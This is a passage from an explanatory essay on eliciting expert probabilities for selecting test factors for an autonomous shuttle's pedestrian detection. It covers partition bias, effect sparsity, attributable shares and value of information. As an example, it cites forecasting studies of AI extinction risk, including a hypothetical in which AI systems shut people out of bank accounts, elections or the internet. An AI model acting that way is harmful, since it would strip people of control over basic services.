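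Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that the effect arises because people begin by giving every item on a list an equal share, then adjust the shares too little to reflect what they know. The answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided up, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They argue that availability, ambiguity and people's guesses about what the experimenter wants can't fully account for the effect. Insufficient adjustment would also explain Fischhoff and colleagues' finding that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two.

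An experiment in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) separates this explanation from availability. People judged how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. Listing each alternative on its own line raised the probability, but naming them within one item, as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school", did not. Nobody needed reminding of these famous schools, so availability may still matter for factors that engineers have forgotten. But an item that reads "weather (rain, fog, low sun)" will probably get one item's share, however many examples are in the brackets.

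### Splitting and merging items

A simple formula describes the effect. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) uses a model of this kind, a weighted mix of what a person believes and an equal division among the items:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (number of items ÷ length of list)

The number of items is the number of lines the event takes up in the list, and w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person divides 100 percent equally).

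Suppose an engineer has to say what share of missed pedestrians each condition will mainly account for. Her list has four items: weather, clothing, parked vehicles and everything else. She believes that weather will account for 30 percent, and her w is 0.5. She will say:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.275

Now a colleague replaces "weather" with rain, fog and low sun. The list has six items, three of which are weather, and her answers for those three will add up to:

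0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 3/6 = 0.40

The probability she gives weather has risen from 27.5 to 40 percent, although her belief hasn't changed. If she believes everything else accounts for 20 percent, her answer for that item falls from 22.5 to about 18 percent, only because the list became longer.

The effect in experiments can be as large as this or larger. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise this sort of estimation, to estimate probabilities for the size of the society's membership in five years. One group saw five ranges, one of which was "more than 1,000", and its median answer for that range was 12 percent. The other group saw four separate ranges above 1,000, and these came to 27 percent. Equal shares would have given 20 and 80 percent, a gap of 60 points instead of 15, so w is about 0.25.

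Business students with some training in probability did worse when they judged where two stock indices would stand at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, which most of them knew nothing about, the median probability of 4,000 or below was 25 percent when that outcome was one of four ranges and 75 percent when it was split into three of the four. These medians match giving each range an equal share, so w was 1. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25 and 50 percent, which makes w about 0.5. In a related experiment, people estimated how often different shapes had flashed on a screen. Those who had seen the shapes more often and for longer were less biased, but still biased. An engineer who has replayed many hours of video from the shuttle's cameras should therefore be less influenced by the layout of the list than one who hasn't.

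Having money at stake doesn't remove the effect. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes an experiment in which people traded bets on the temperature in Münster. The prices implied a 35.4 percent chance of 20 to 23.9 degrees and a 49.6 percent chance of anything warmer, for a total of 85 percent, but the price of a single bet covering both ranges implied 70.7 percent. Letting people give a range of probabilities instead of one number doesn't remove the effect either, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

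The wording of a question can also change how people divide up the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 30 percent. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on a Sunday, the median was 15 percent, close to one in seven. The first wording suggests two possibilities rather than the seven suggested by the second. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the results, with smaller effects. Reviewing the replication, Espinosa (2025) counts eleven measured effects, of which seven were in the original direction but smaller and two were indistinguishable from zero. The bias is real, but probably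 smaller than the early studies suggested.

The problem remains if you ask about each factor separately. "Is low sun active?" has two possible answers, so an engineer who has no idea will tend towards 50 percent. If she gives 50 percent to each of 20 factors, she implies that about ten of them are active. Replacing weather with rain, fog and low sun raises that number to eleven.

A team can run into the same trouble when it divides its test runs among the factors. In another experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, business students weighted the features of a job and gave job security a weight of 0.30. When the researchers split job security into the stability of the firm and the security of the person's own post, another group gave the two parts 0.20 and 0.24, or 0.44 together.

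### Features that people don't notice

A list of factors contains only what people think of, however carefully a team divides it up. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an excerpt from a 2019 paper, point out that engineers often write test plans according to how a person would perceive the scene. A plan for a child on a pedestrian crossing might vary the child's size and clothing, the weather and the clutter in the background. A system that has learned from examples may classify the world differently, so a plan that looks thorough to a person may miss distinctions that affect the system's behaviour.

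Their hypothetical example is a system that uses the colour of people's shirts to predict whether they will step into the road, because the two happened to go together in its training data. The test designers don't vary shirt colour because they don't know it affects the prediction. Nobody could discover this rule by looking at the street, whereas engineers could foresee the shuttle's trouble with pale coats from a camera picture.

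The same bias can affect the explanation of a failure. Suppose the shuttle fails to stop for a pedestrian in a red shirt on a bright winter morning. The engineers will probably blame the sun rather than the shirt, because the sun would have bothered them too, and they may consider the problem solved once they fit a better lens hood. Koopman and colleagues still consider human-designed tests an excellent starting point for checking whether a vehicle can detect pedestrians and obstacles. They don't estimate how often a learned system depends on something people overlook, and a made-up example can't show that. But the example does give engineers a reason not to assume a factor is harmless just because it wouldn't trouble a human driver.

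### Where to look for factors

The simplest way to build a list is to ask the engineers what could make the shuttle fail to detect a pedestrian. This takes an afternoon and can bring in unpublished local knowledge, such as which camera housing gets dusty by midday, but the list will include only the factors the engineers happen to think of.

Guide words make recall more systematic. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if there were "no", "more", "less" or "other than" the intended amount of something. For the light on the shuttle's route, "less" suggests dusk and underpasses, "more" suggests low sun, and "other than" might suggest the flashing lights of an ambulance. This way, the team can think of low sun even if no member has seen a camera fail in glare, although somebody must first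 think of applying the words to light.

A published catalogue of factors draws on many people's experience. *Collection and classification of influence parameters for safety effectiveness of ADAS* (Guo, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) lists 94 parameters that could affect driver assistance systems. The researchers started with 31 publications, five sets of standard vehicle tests, an accident codebook and studies of reports on automated vehicles in California. They then asked 25 experts to rate the parameters they had found and add any that were missing. They sorted 77 parameters into levels of importance, leaving out the experts' additions because the other experts hadn't rated them. If the remaining 17 were all experts' additions, the researchers had missed almost a fifth of the catalogue in their document search.

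The catalogue works well as a checklist, but its importance levels are less useful for choosing factors. In the publication-based part of the score, a parameter received three points whenever researchers called it important or varied it in a test, and one point when they only mentioned it. A parameter can therefore score highly because researchers have often studied it. The levels also apply to driver assistance in general, not to any particular vehicle.

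Accident records show what has hurt people, though mostly in crashes involving human drivers. Guo and colleagues used a codebook of 81 main contributing factors and had to remove those, such as alcohol, that affect only human drivers. Adding factors that affect only machines is much harder, because investigators of ordinary crashes had no reason to record them. The Californian reports help because companies that test automated vehicles in the state have to report collisions and occasions when automated driving disengaged. Guo and colleagues took only the external causes from these reports and excluded system failures. If a company had recorded a failure to detect a pedestrian in glare as a software failure, that report would not have added glare to the catalogue.

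In automated search, a computer looks for dangerous combinations in a simulator, for instance by moving towards runs in which the vehicle comes closer to a collision. As with random sampling, someone has to supply the parameters first. Guo and colleagues mention a search by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2016) on a camera-based system for detecting pedestrians. Its five parameters came from discussions with an expert and covered the speeds of the vehicle and the pedestrian and the pedestrian's position and orientation. Because the sun's position was not a parameter, the search could not have found any trouble the system had with low sun.

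### What companies do

In 2022 Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people at seven Swedish companies for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). All the interviewees had experience of testing automated driving. Test scenarios were still selected mostly by hand. One interviewee described experts trying to list all the known weaknesses of a function and the conditions that trigger them. Another described engineers defining the boundaries of the operational design domain and writing scenarios from those.

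One interviewee, a senior engineer, said that expert knowledge gives a good foundation early on but "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". Another said that engineers don't know everything about real traffic, and that what they come up with depends on their own experience and how they perceive risk. One company had recently started to involve developers as well as testers in creating and selecting scenarios, because developers know the design better. Song and colleagues recommend combining several approaches, since each has weaknesses. The sample was small, with thirteen people in one country, and companies may have automated more of the work since 2022.

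A later study, *Minimum Critical Test Scenario Set Selection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), compared engineers' plans directly with a systematic selection. Balint Toth and a colleague in Budapest collected more than 1,000 test runs from regulations, standards and consumer test protocols. A vehicle's maker fills in a questionnaire about what the vehicle can do and where it will operate. A spreadsheet then scores how closely each run matches the answers and removes near-duplicates. The researchers applied this method to three past projects of a testing company, whose engineers had planned the tests mainly from experience. Two of the projects involved low-speed people movers much like the shuttle.

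In all three projects, the method found several runs that were missing from the engineers' plans and that experts judged relevant on review. At most 20 percent of its choices were not entirely relevant. So the original plans had gaps by the experts' standards. It is less clear whether the gaps mattered, because the study didn't include running the extra tests, and the vehicles might have passed them all. The engineers' plans also contained runs that the method didn't select, partly because the plans included many similar runs and the method removes near-duplicates.

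The method would not have found low sun either. When it compares runs, it records the lighting only as daylight or night, so it would remove one of two runs that differed only in the position of the sun as a duplicate. Toth and a colleague acknowledge that their database may not fully capture rare cases or conditions such as bad weather and poor visibility. The method can help a team include factors it has overlooked but regulators and standards bodies have already identified, but it also depends on experts to set the weights in the scoring.

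### Rules for drawing up the list

Each engineer should write a list alone, before anyone discusses the factors or opens a catalogue. Once one person has read out a list, the others tend to think along the same lines. It also helps to include people with different jobs, such as a camera specialist, a developer who knows the training images and someone who rides in the shuttle every day.

Separate lists also give a rough idea of how much everyone has missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one engineer lists 12 factors and another lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The first engineer found six of the second's ten, or 60 percent. If she found the same share of all the factors there are, the total is:

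12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The two lists together contain 16 different factors, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the engineers think independently and that every factor is equally easy to think of. But both will name the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so four is better treated as a minimum. The estimate also leaves out factors, like the shirt colour, that neither engineer could have noticed.

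The combined list then needs an item for everything else, phrased as a question with a numerical answer: "What is the probability that at least one factor not on this list is active?" Before answering, the engineers should try to name some candidates and give each its own line. Their answer is likely to be too low, because people in the fault-tree experiment assigned little of the missing probability to "other". If they answer 30 percent despite this tendency, they have good reason to keep looking and to save some test runs for conditions that nobody picked.

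The last rule is to use a second list that divides the same possibilities differently. Half the engineers could get weather as one item, and the other half could get rain, fog and low sun. If the totals for weather are close, the layout probably made little difference. If they are 27.5 and 40 percent, as in the earlier example, the formula gives the strength of the pull and the underlying belief:

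w = (0.40 − 0.275) ÷ (3/6 − 1/4) = 0.5

belief = (0.275 − 0.5 × 1/4) ÷ 0.5 = 0.30

With only a few engineers, the two halves may differ because they contain different people, so a difference between them is a warning sign and not a precise correction. The same engineers could fill in both lists, but their first answers are likely to influence their second. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) presents a model to estimate and correct for both biases in surveys that experts complete without an interviewer. A small team without such a model can at least leave a week between the two lists.

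## Stating relevance as a probability

Once the shuttle's engineers have listed the factors, they have to say how much each one matters. The easiest way is to rate each from 1 to 5. Suppose one engineer gives low sun a 4 and her colleague gives it a 2. In testing, the shuttle then misses four pedestrians in 1,000 in low sun and one in 1,000 in other light. The first engineer feels vindicated because the miss rate was four times as high in low sun. The second does too, because the shuttle still detected 996 of every 1,000 pedestrians and seldom faces the sun anyway. No test result could show that either engineer was wrong, so neither can learn from the tests.

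Ratings are also hard to calculate with. A 4 doesn't mean twice as much relevance as a 2, so multiplying it by exposure makes no sense. Averaging the two engineers' ratings gives a 3, which neither of them believes is right.

### Writing a question that has an answer

"Does low sun matter?" is no better. Almost any condition changes the failure rate a little, so the answer would be yes for nearly every factor on the list. "Does low sun at least double the failure rate?" is better, but engineers could still have different sun angles or kinds of failure in mind, much as the specialists who rated the driverless pod made different assumptions about it. The engineers may also be comparing low sun with an overcast noon, or with all the other conditions the shuttle operates in, including fog and darkness.

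A version that closes the gaps is longer:

"The shuttle faces 200,000 simulated encounters with an unclouded sun 5 to 15 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees of straight ahead, and 200,000 matching encounters with the sun 40 degrees up and behind the shuttle. Will the first set have at least twice as many encounters in which the shuttle fails to detect the pedestrian in time to stop?"

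The question should include the number of runs because failures are rare. If low sun doubles the rate from one miss in 1,000 to two, then 20,000 runs without low sun will produce about 20 misses, and 20,000 runs with it will produce about 40. By chance, the measured ratio could fall anywhere between roughly 1.2 and 3.4. With 200,000 runs of each kind, the range narrows to about 1.7 to 2.4.

It also matters that the question is about the number of failures, not the average safety margin. *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs* (Box and Meyer, 1985) reanalyses a Japanese welding experiment in which changing the material altered the welds' average strength and also seemed to make their strength much more variable. If low sun made the shuttle's stopping gap more variable without changing its average, the average would not show the extra collisions.

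Experts rarely produce questions in this finished form. For *Conditional Trees*, a study of risks from AI, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts and left the exact wording to a separate team of question writers. The writers drafted several versions of each idea and looked for cases where the answer would be yes even though the expert's idea had not come true, and for the reverse. The question about low sun could produce a false no if all the simulated pedestrians wore dark coats, or a false yes if the simulator drew glare more harshly than the real camera records it. In the second case, an engineer who knew the camera well would lose marks for being right. A few runs on a track would help to catch the exaggerated glare.

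Making a question more precise can lose some of its original meaning. One interviewed expert proposed that a warning sign would be the arrival of advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The final question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90 percent confident such an AI existed. That question has a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on Carlsmith's own judgement.

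### The probability that a factor is active

Let p1 be the failure rate in the low-sun runs and p0 the rate in the comparison runs. Low sun is active if p1 is at least twice p0, so an engineer can state its relevance as:

P(p1/p0 ≥ 2)

The test results show whether the event in the brackets happened, so the team can score her answer. The probability doesn't distinguish a moderate effect from a huge one, though. An engineer who expects the rate to rise by a factor of 3 and one who expects a factor of 20 may both answer 0.9. Asking them about a factor of 5 as well would separate them.

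An engineer who defaults to 0.5 for all 20 factors is implying that about ten are active, and experience in industry suggests that is too many. Industrial statisticians run screening experiments, in which they vary many factors at once in a few runs to find the few with large effects. Box and Meyer analyse such experiments by assuming "effect sparsity", which means that only a small proportion of effects are active and the rest are close to zero.

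Meyer (1985), in *Analysis of Factorial Experiments*, calculated the share of effects that experimenters had declared significant in each of ten published experiments of 16 or 32 runs. The share ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 and averaged 0.20. SAS's *Plackett-Burman Designs* describes software that uses a method Box and Meyer published in 1986, and its default value is also 0.2.

At 0.2, four of the shuttle's 20 factors would be active. The 0.2 figure is a rough starting point. Meyer acknowledges that published experiments may be a biased sample. His count includes combinations of factors as well as single ones, and "significant" meant too large to be noise, which is a different threshold from a doubling. Box and Meyer, drawing on a similar set of textbook examples, suggested a range of 0.15 to 0.45 and used 0.30. None of the experiments involved a neural network. Still, if the starting point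 is 0.2, an engineer who answers 0.7 for low sun has to say what she knows about it that sets it apart from the average factor.

The starting point also affects what people conclude from a small experiment. In Meyer's model, if we know the size of the noise, the odds that an effect is active are:

odds = α/(1 − α) × (1/k) × exp[(z²/2) × (1 − 1/k²)]

Here α is the prior probability that the effect is active, z is the measured effect divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and k is the spread of measured effects when they are active divided by their spread when they are pure noise. The table uses a k of 10, which is about the average from Meyer's ten experiments.

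| Measured effect, in multiples of the noise | Probability that it is active, if α = 0.2 | Probability that it is active, if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 15% | 42% |
| 3 | 68% | 90% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99% |

The prior matters most when the result is middling. If an effect is twice the size of the noise, someone who started at 0.2 will think it is probably not real, while someone who started at 0.5 will still put the probability at about 0.5. If the effect is large, both will conclude that it is real. In an injection-moulding experiment with eight factors, Box and Meyer varied α from 0.15 to 0.45 and k from 5 to 15, and the same few effects stood out each time.

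Giving every factor the same prior ignores what the expert knows about each one. In *Quantifying and using expert opinion for variable-selection problems in regression*, Garthwaite and Dickey (1996) describe a method for the chemical industry that represents an expert's opinion when it is uncertain which variables affect the product. They mention experimental design as one use for the result. The method separates the expert's belief about whether a variable has any effect worth mentioning from their belief about how large the effect is if it does.

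Garthwaite and Dickey's earlier report, *Elicitation of Prior Distributions For Variable-Selection Problems in Regression* (1990), works through a real case. An industrial chemist wanted to reduce the waste from making a chloride compound. He was sure that four factors affected the amount of waste and unsure about three others. He gave the temperature of the incoming gases a 0.2 probability of having an effect, and the pressure and the "back-mix" temperature 0.1 each. If the gas temperature did matter, his probability for the back-mix temperature would rise to 0.2. Learning whether the pressure mattered would not change his probabilities for the other two.

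These answers are enough to work out the probability of every combination. The chance that neither temperature matters is 1 − 0.2 − (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.74, and the chance that none of the three factors matters is:

0.74 × 0.9 = 0.666

The chemist thought each factor unlikely to matter, but his judgements implied a one-in-three chance that at least one did. An engineer who drops three such factors from a test plan because each is unlikely to matter runs the same risk of leaving out one that does. Garthwaite and Dickey advise including every variable with a nontrivial chance of a marked effect, since missing an important one could be a serious error.

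Most of their method concerns the size of the effects. They simply asked the chemist for the probability that each variable matters at all, and they don't report whether his answers proved right.

### The factor's share of failures

To take account of exposure as well as effect, the engineers can estimate the share of all failures that would disappear if the factor lost its effect. With e for exposure, this is:

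share = e(p1 − p0) / (e·p1 + (1 − e)·p0)

The denominator is the overall failure rate, and the numerator is the part of that rate that the factor adds. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a disease is due to a cause such as smoking.

Suppose that on the winter timetable 5 percent of encounters happen in low sun, with p1 = 0.004 and p0 = 0.001:

share = 0.05 × 0.003 / (0.05 × 0.004 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.00015 / 0.00115 = 0.13

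Low sun accounts for 13 percent of the winter's failures. If low sun never prevents a failure, this share is also the probability that a randomly chosen winter failure would not have happened without the sun's effect. Over a whole year, with one encounter in a hundred in low sun, the share falls to about 3 percent. Drizzle that raises the failure rate by only a fifth but is present in 30 percent of encounters would account for nearly 6 percent of the year's failures, about twice as many as low sun.

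The share of failures that happen *in* low sun is larger, at 0.0002 / 0.00115, or 17 percent, because some of those pedestrians would have gone undetected in any light. A lens coating that removed the effect of glare would prevent 13 percent of the winter's failures. Keeping the shuttle in the depot whenever the sun is low would prevent 17 percent, but would also cancel a twentieth of the service.

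Dividing the formula through by p0 leaves only the exposure and the ratio r = p1/p0:

share = e(r − 1) / (1 + e(r − 1))

An engineer may have a fair idea of how much worse the shuttle performs in glare without knowing how often it fails in either condition. The team can calculate the shuttle's exposure to glare, so she only has to judge the ratio of the two failure rates.

If she is unsure of the ratio, the team should work out the share for each possible ratio and then average the shares, rather than calculate one share from her average ratio. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that low sun has no effect and a 30 percent chance that it raises the rate elevenfold. Her average ratio is 4, which gives the same 13 percent share as before. But the two possibilities give shares of 0 and 33 percent, and the average weighted by their probabilities is 10 percent.

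The formula also requires fair comparison runs. If low sun on the real route usually comes with frost and crowds of schoolchildren, there will be more failures on those mornings than the sun alone explains. The formula counts all failures equally, so a team that expects some to be much worse than others needs to calculate the shares for each level of severity.

### The value of a test result

Tests cost money, and a team deciding whether to pay for one needs to know how much the result is likely to tell them. Suppose the harm that worries the operator is that the shuttle injures a pedestrian in its first three years. An engineer puts the probability at 0.10. The team could hire a track for a week of low-sun tests, which she thinks the shuttle will pass with probability 0.7. If it passes, her probability of harm will fall to 0.04, and if it fails, it will rise to 0.24. The numbers are consistent,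 because they average back to where she started:

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.10

One way to measure how good a probability is takes the squared difference between it and the outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. For someone who states a probability p and is well calibrated, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). Without the test it is:

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

With the test it is:

0.7 × (0.04 × 0.96) + 0.3 × (0.24 × 0.76) = 0.0816

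The expected fall in error from the test is 0.0084. Knowing for certain whether the harm will happen would reduce the error from 0.09 to zero, so the test achieves about 9 percent (0.0084 / 0.09) of the reduction that certainty would.

A test scores well on this measure only if its result is in real doubt and would change the estimate. Suppose the engineer were 99 percent sure of a pass, but a failure would raise her probability of harm to 0.50. The test would be worth less than 2 percent of what certainty would be worth, because a failure is so unlikely. Similarly, a team that is already 97 percent sure that low sun is active would gain little from a test that confirms it, and would do better to fix the camera.

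People's answers often fail the consistency check. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an expert who first puts the probability of an event at 10 percent. He then estimates the probability of a related event, and how likely the first event would be if the related one did or didn't happen. Together, these estimates imply a probability of 13 percent for the first event. The post treats the discrepancy as useful because it shows that thinking about the related event changed his mind. That seems right for a conversation, but the two figures should agree before anyone calculates the value of a test. Otherwise, part of the test's apparent value comes from the engineer making her own beliefs consistent, which she could have done without running the test.

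The engineer must also decide whether "harm after a fail" assumes that anyone reacts to the failure. If the makers would respond by replacing the camera, the shuttle might be safer after a failed test than after a passed one. The same problem arose with McCaslin and colleagues' study, in which the experts thought human extinction more likely if AI systems first did serious but limited damage. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, replied that in an earlier project people worried about AI had lowered their estimates when they assumed escalating warnings that involved many deaths or much damage. For the shuttle, it is simplest to ask for the probability of harm if the operator puts the tested version into service unchanged.

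A test can reduce squared error without improving the decision. If the operator would start the service at any probability of harm below 0.30, the plan would be the same at 0.04 and 0.24, so the test wouldn't help with that decision. If the limit were 0.15, a failed test would stop the launch.

### Asking experts which results would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then usually looked for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an earlier date and would raise that probability a lot. The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions.

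Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question to narrow down the list, then about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. For comparison, they did the same for popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative than the ones from the sites. The gap was larger for questions with later dates, but not statistically significant.

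Despite the ninefold difference, both kinds of question were worth little. The average interview question for 2030 was worth about 1.2 percent of certainty, and the average question from the sites about 0.1 percent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an earlier project by the same institute that found more informative questions. For at least half the people in each of its two camps, some question was worth at least 5 to 10 percent of certainty. The institute measures information with logarithms instead of squares, so percentages from the two scales aren't interchangeable. On the institute's scale, the shuttle's track test would be worth 13 percent instead of 9. A direct test of a vehicle ought to reveal more about that vehicle than an event in 2030 can reveal about 2100, but an engineer who values every test on her list at 13 percent is probably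 overestimating their value.

With eight forecasters, one person can decide the ranking. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. It averaged 3.55 percent of certainty, but one forecaster's answers put it at 25 percent, and the average would be about 0.5 percent without them. That forecaster gave the event a one in 200 chance but would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

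The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The eight people who scored them had helped choose which ones to score. The researchers chose the sites' questions for their popularity, and the people who wrote those mostly weren't trying to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't surprising that a deliberate search for informative questions found more of them.

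A more basic limitation is that nobody can yet check the extinction forecasts against the outcome. The figures measure how much the forecasters expect to change their minds. The forecasters may be wrong about that, or right about it and still wrong about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would. The shuttle's engineers can make the same check within weeks by writing down 0.04 and 0.24 before the track test and asking for a new estimate afterwards. In a few years they will also know whether the shuttle has hurt anyone.

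The interview question itself is very easy to reuse. A good question for an engineer who has just rated 20 factors is "Which test result, with at least a one-in-ten chance of happening, would most change your mind about whether this shuttle is safe?"

### Combinations of factors

So far low sun has had a single failure rate, 0.004, but that figure may be an average over very different cases. Suppose a quarter of pedestrians wear pale coats and the failure rates are:

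| | Dark coat | Pale coat |
|---|---|---|
| Other light | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Low sun | 0.002 | 0.010 |

In low sun the average is 0.75 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.010 = 0.004, as before. Low sun doubles the rate for dark coats and multiplies it by ten for pale ones, so its effect is five times as large for pale coats. As with a single factor, an engineer can state a belief about this by giving the probability that the ratio for pale coats is at least twice the ratio for dark ones.

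The coat isn't active when judged alone, because a pale coat raises the failure rate from 0.00105 to 0.00145 when averaged over all light on the winter timetable, well short of a doubling. An engineer who gives clothing a low probability of being active is right, but if the testers drop it and dress every dummy in a dark coat, they will never test the worst case. They will also measure a ratio of 2 for low sun, exactly at the threshold, and may well conclude that low sun is harmless.

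Shares of failures overlap in such cases. Low sun accounts for 13 percent of the failures and pale coats for about 9 percent, but together they account for 13 percent, not 22. Every failure due to a pale coat also requires low sun, so removing either cause would prevent it.

Asking about every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty factors have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At a minute each, the pairs alone would take over three hours. Prior probabilities also have to be much lower for pairs than for single factors, since a prior of 0.2 for each pair would mean expecting 38 active pairs.

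Predicting which pairs will matter is difficult too. The nine factors in the welding experiment formed 36 pairs, and its designers expected only four of those pairs to matter. Only the drying period and the material clearly affected the average strength, and none of the four pairs had an effect distinguishable from noise. Box and Meyer sympathise with an investigator who objects that it is illogical to have to guess which pairs matter when the experiment is meant to find out which single factors do.

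They suggest relying on the design of the experiment instead. If only a few factors are active, testers can arrange the runs so that every pair of factors appears in all four combinations of their values. The welding experiment covered all 36 pairs this way in 16 runs. For the shuttle, 32 well-chosen settings of 20 two-valued factors would include every combination of every pair eight times, with thousands of simulated encounters at each setting.

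Using so few runs makes the results harder to interpret. Box's *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments* gives the example of a standard 12-run design, in which the measured effect of each factor also includes plus or minus a third of the effect of every pair of factors that excludes it. With 11 factors, that is 45 pairs. In the injection-moulding experiment, one of the large effects could have come from any of four pairs.

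Expert judgement can help at that point. Meyer repeats two rules of thumb from earlier statisticians. The first is that single factors are more likely to matter than pairs, and pairs more likely than groups of three. The second is that factors with large effects of their own are more likely to be part of combinations that matter. Two of the four moulding pairs included one of the two pressures that had large effects, so it would make sense to test those two pairs next. The rules have exceptions. If engineers have already tuned two factors one at a time, such as the duration and temperature of a chemical reaction, each may show little effect alone while the pair has a large one. The same could happen with a camera whose makers adjusted exposure time and contrast separately.

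Experts can judge every combination of factors when there are only a handful. McCaslin and colleagues took the four questions the superforecasters had found most informative and asked about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers, whose probabilities had to add up to 100 percent. On average, the seven people who answered considered extinction 10.7 times as likely as in their current estimates if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. By then two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates of the risk, perhaps because of events in the intervening months or because working through the scenarios had changed their minds. With 20 factors there would be over a million combinations, so the shuttle's engineers could do this only for the three or four factors that worried them most.

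### Matching the measure to the decision

When the engineers choose which factors to vary in a first round of simulation, the most useful figure is the probability that a factor is active. The cut-off should be low, because simulated runs take few resources and leaving out an active factor is the more serious mistake at this stage. Even a cut-off of 0.05 is less cautious than it looks. If the team drops ten factors that each have a 5 percent chance of being active, and the chances are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is active. If an engineer has named a pair of factors as suspicious, both should stay in, whatever their individual probabilities.

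Decisions about the shuttle itself, such as buying a better lens or changing the timetable, depend on how many failures each remedy would prevent, so they require the share of failures.

Value of information is best suited to expensive tests, such as a week on a track, and the team should compare it with the test's price. It is also the measure that takes the most work to obtain. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were willing to propose questions but much less willing to judge them. At 20 minutes a question, a list of 20 tests would take each engineer nearly seven hours, so it makes sense to use this measure only for the three or four most expensive tests on the plan.

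## Taking estimates from experts

Suppose the shuttle's head of testing opens a meeting by giving a probability of 0.7 that low sun is active, then asks the other three engineers, who answer 0.6, 0.75 and 0.7. They may have based their answers on the first one, and nobody can find out afterwards what they believed before the meeting. An elicitation protocol, a fixed order of steps for obtaining such numbers, is meant to prevent this. Much of it controls what each expert hears before answering.

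### Choosing and briefing the panel

Like the group that lists the factors, the panel needs people who understand different causes. It might include an optics engineer, a software developer and someone who has replayed a lot of video from the route. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, although they report that groups gain little from having more than 6 to 12. Their main criterion is whether a person can understand the question.

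Seniority is a poor guide to who will estimate accurately. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people with varying expertise answer 14 questions about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would count. Accuracy had no important correlation with years of experience or with people's ratings of their own knowledge. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those their peers had recommended.

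Experts may also have a stake in the answer, which can bias their estimates. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) calls this motivational bias. The developer of the shuttle's detection software might want low sun to be harmless, because the alternative is months of retraining, while a consultant who sells track tests would gain from the opposite answer. Excluding both would lose two of the most knowledgeable people, so it seems better to have everyone declare their interests in writing and to keep each person's estimates separate. The paper also distinguishes the expert from the decision-maker, who signs off the result, and the analyst, who writes the questions and combines the answers. In a small company one person may have to do two of these jobs, but the manager who wants a launch date shouldn't run the session.

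At the briefing, the facilitator reads the questions aloud and asks the experts what each one means. Bedford and colleagues point out that events are harder to define in engineering design than in the analysis of a finished plant, because later decisions will change the system. The shuttle questions should therefore specify the software version and the lens. Some ambiguity will probably remain. The agencies that collect the reef data had reviewed the reef questions for clarity, but two still proved ambiguous when the answers came in.

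The experts next answer practice questions. Rae and Alexander report that sample tasks with feedback reduce systematic over- and underestimation and make experts less confident, which is usually an improvement. They caution that most of this research used questions about known facts, so the benefit may not carry over fully to forecasts. Questions about tomorrow's weather would give the engineers practice with probabilities. Questions about factors the team tested on last year's software would also give them practice with cameras, and the organisers could use these questions to score them.

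### Asking for a number

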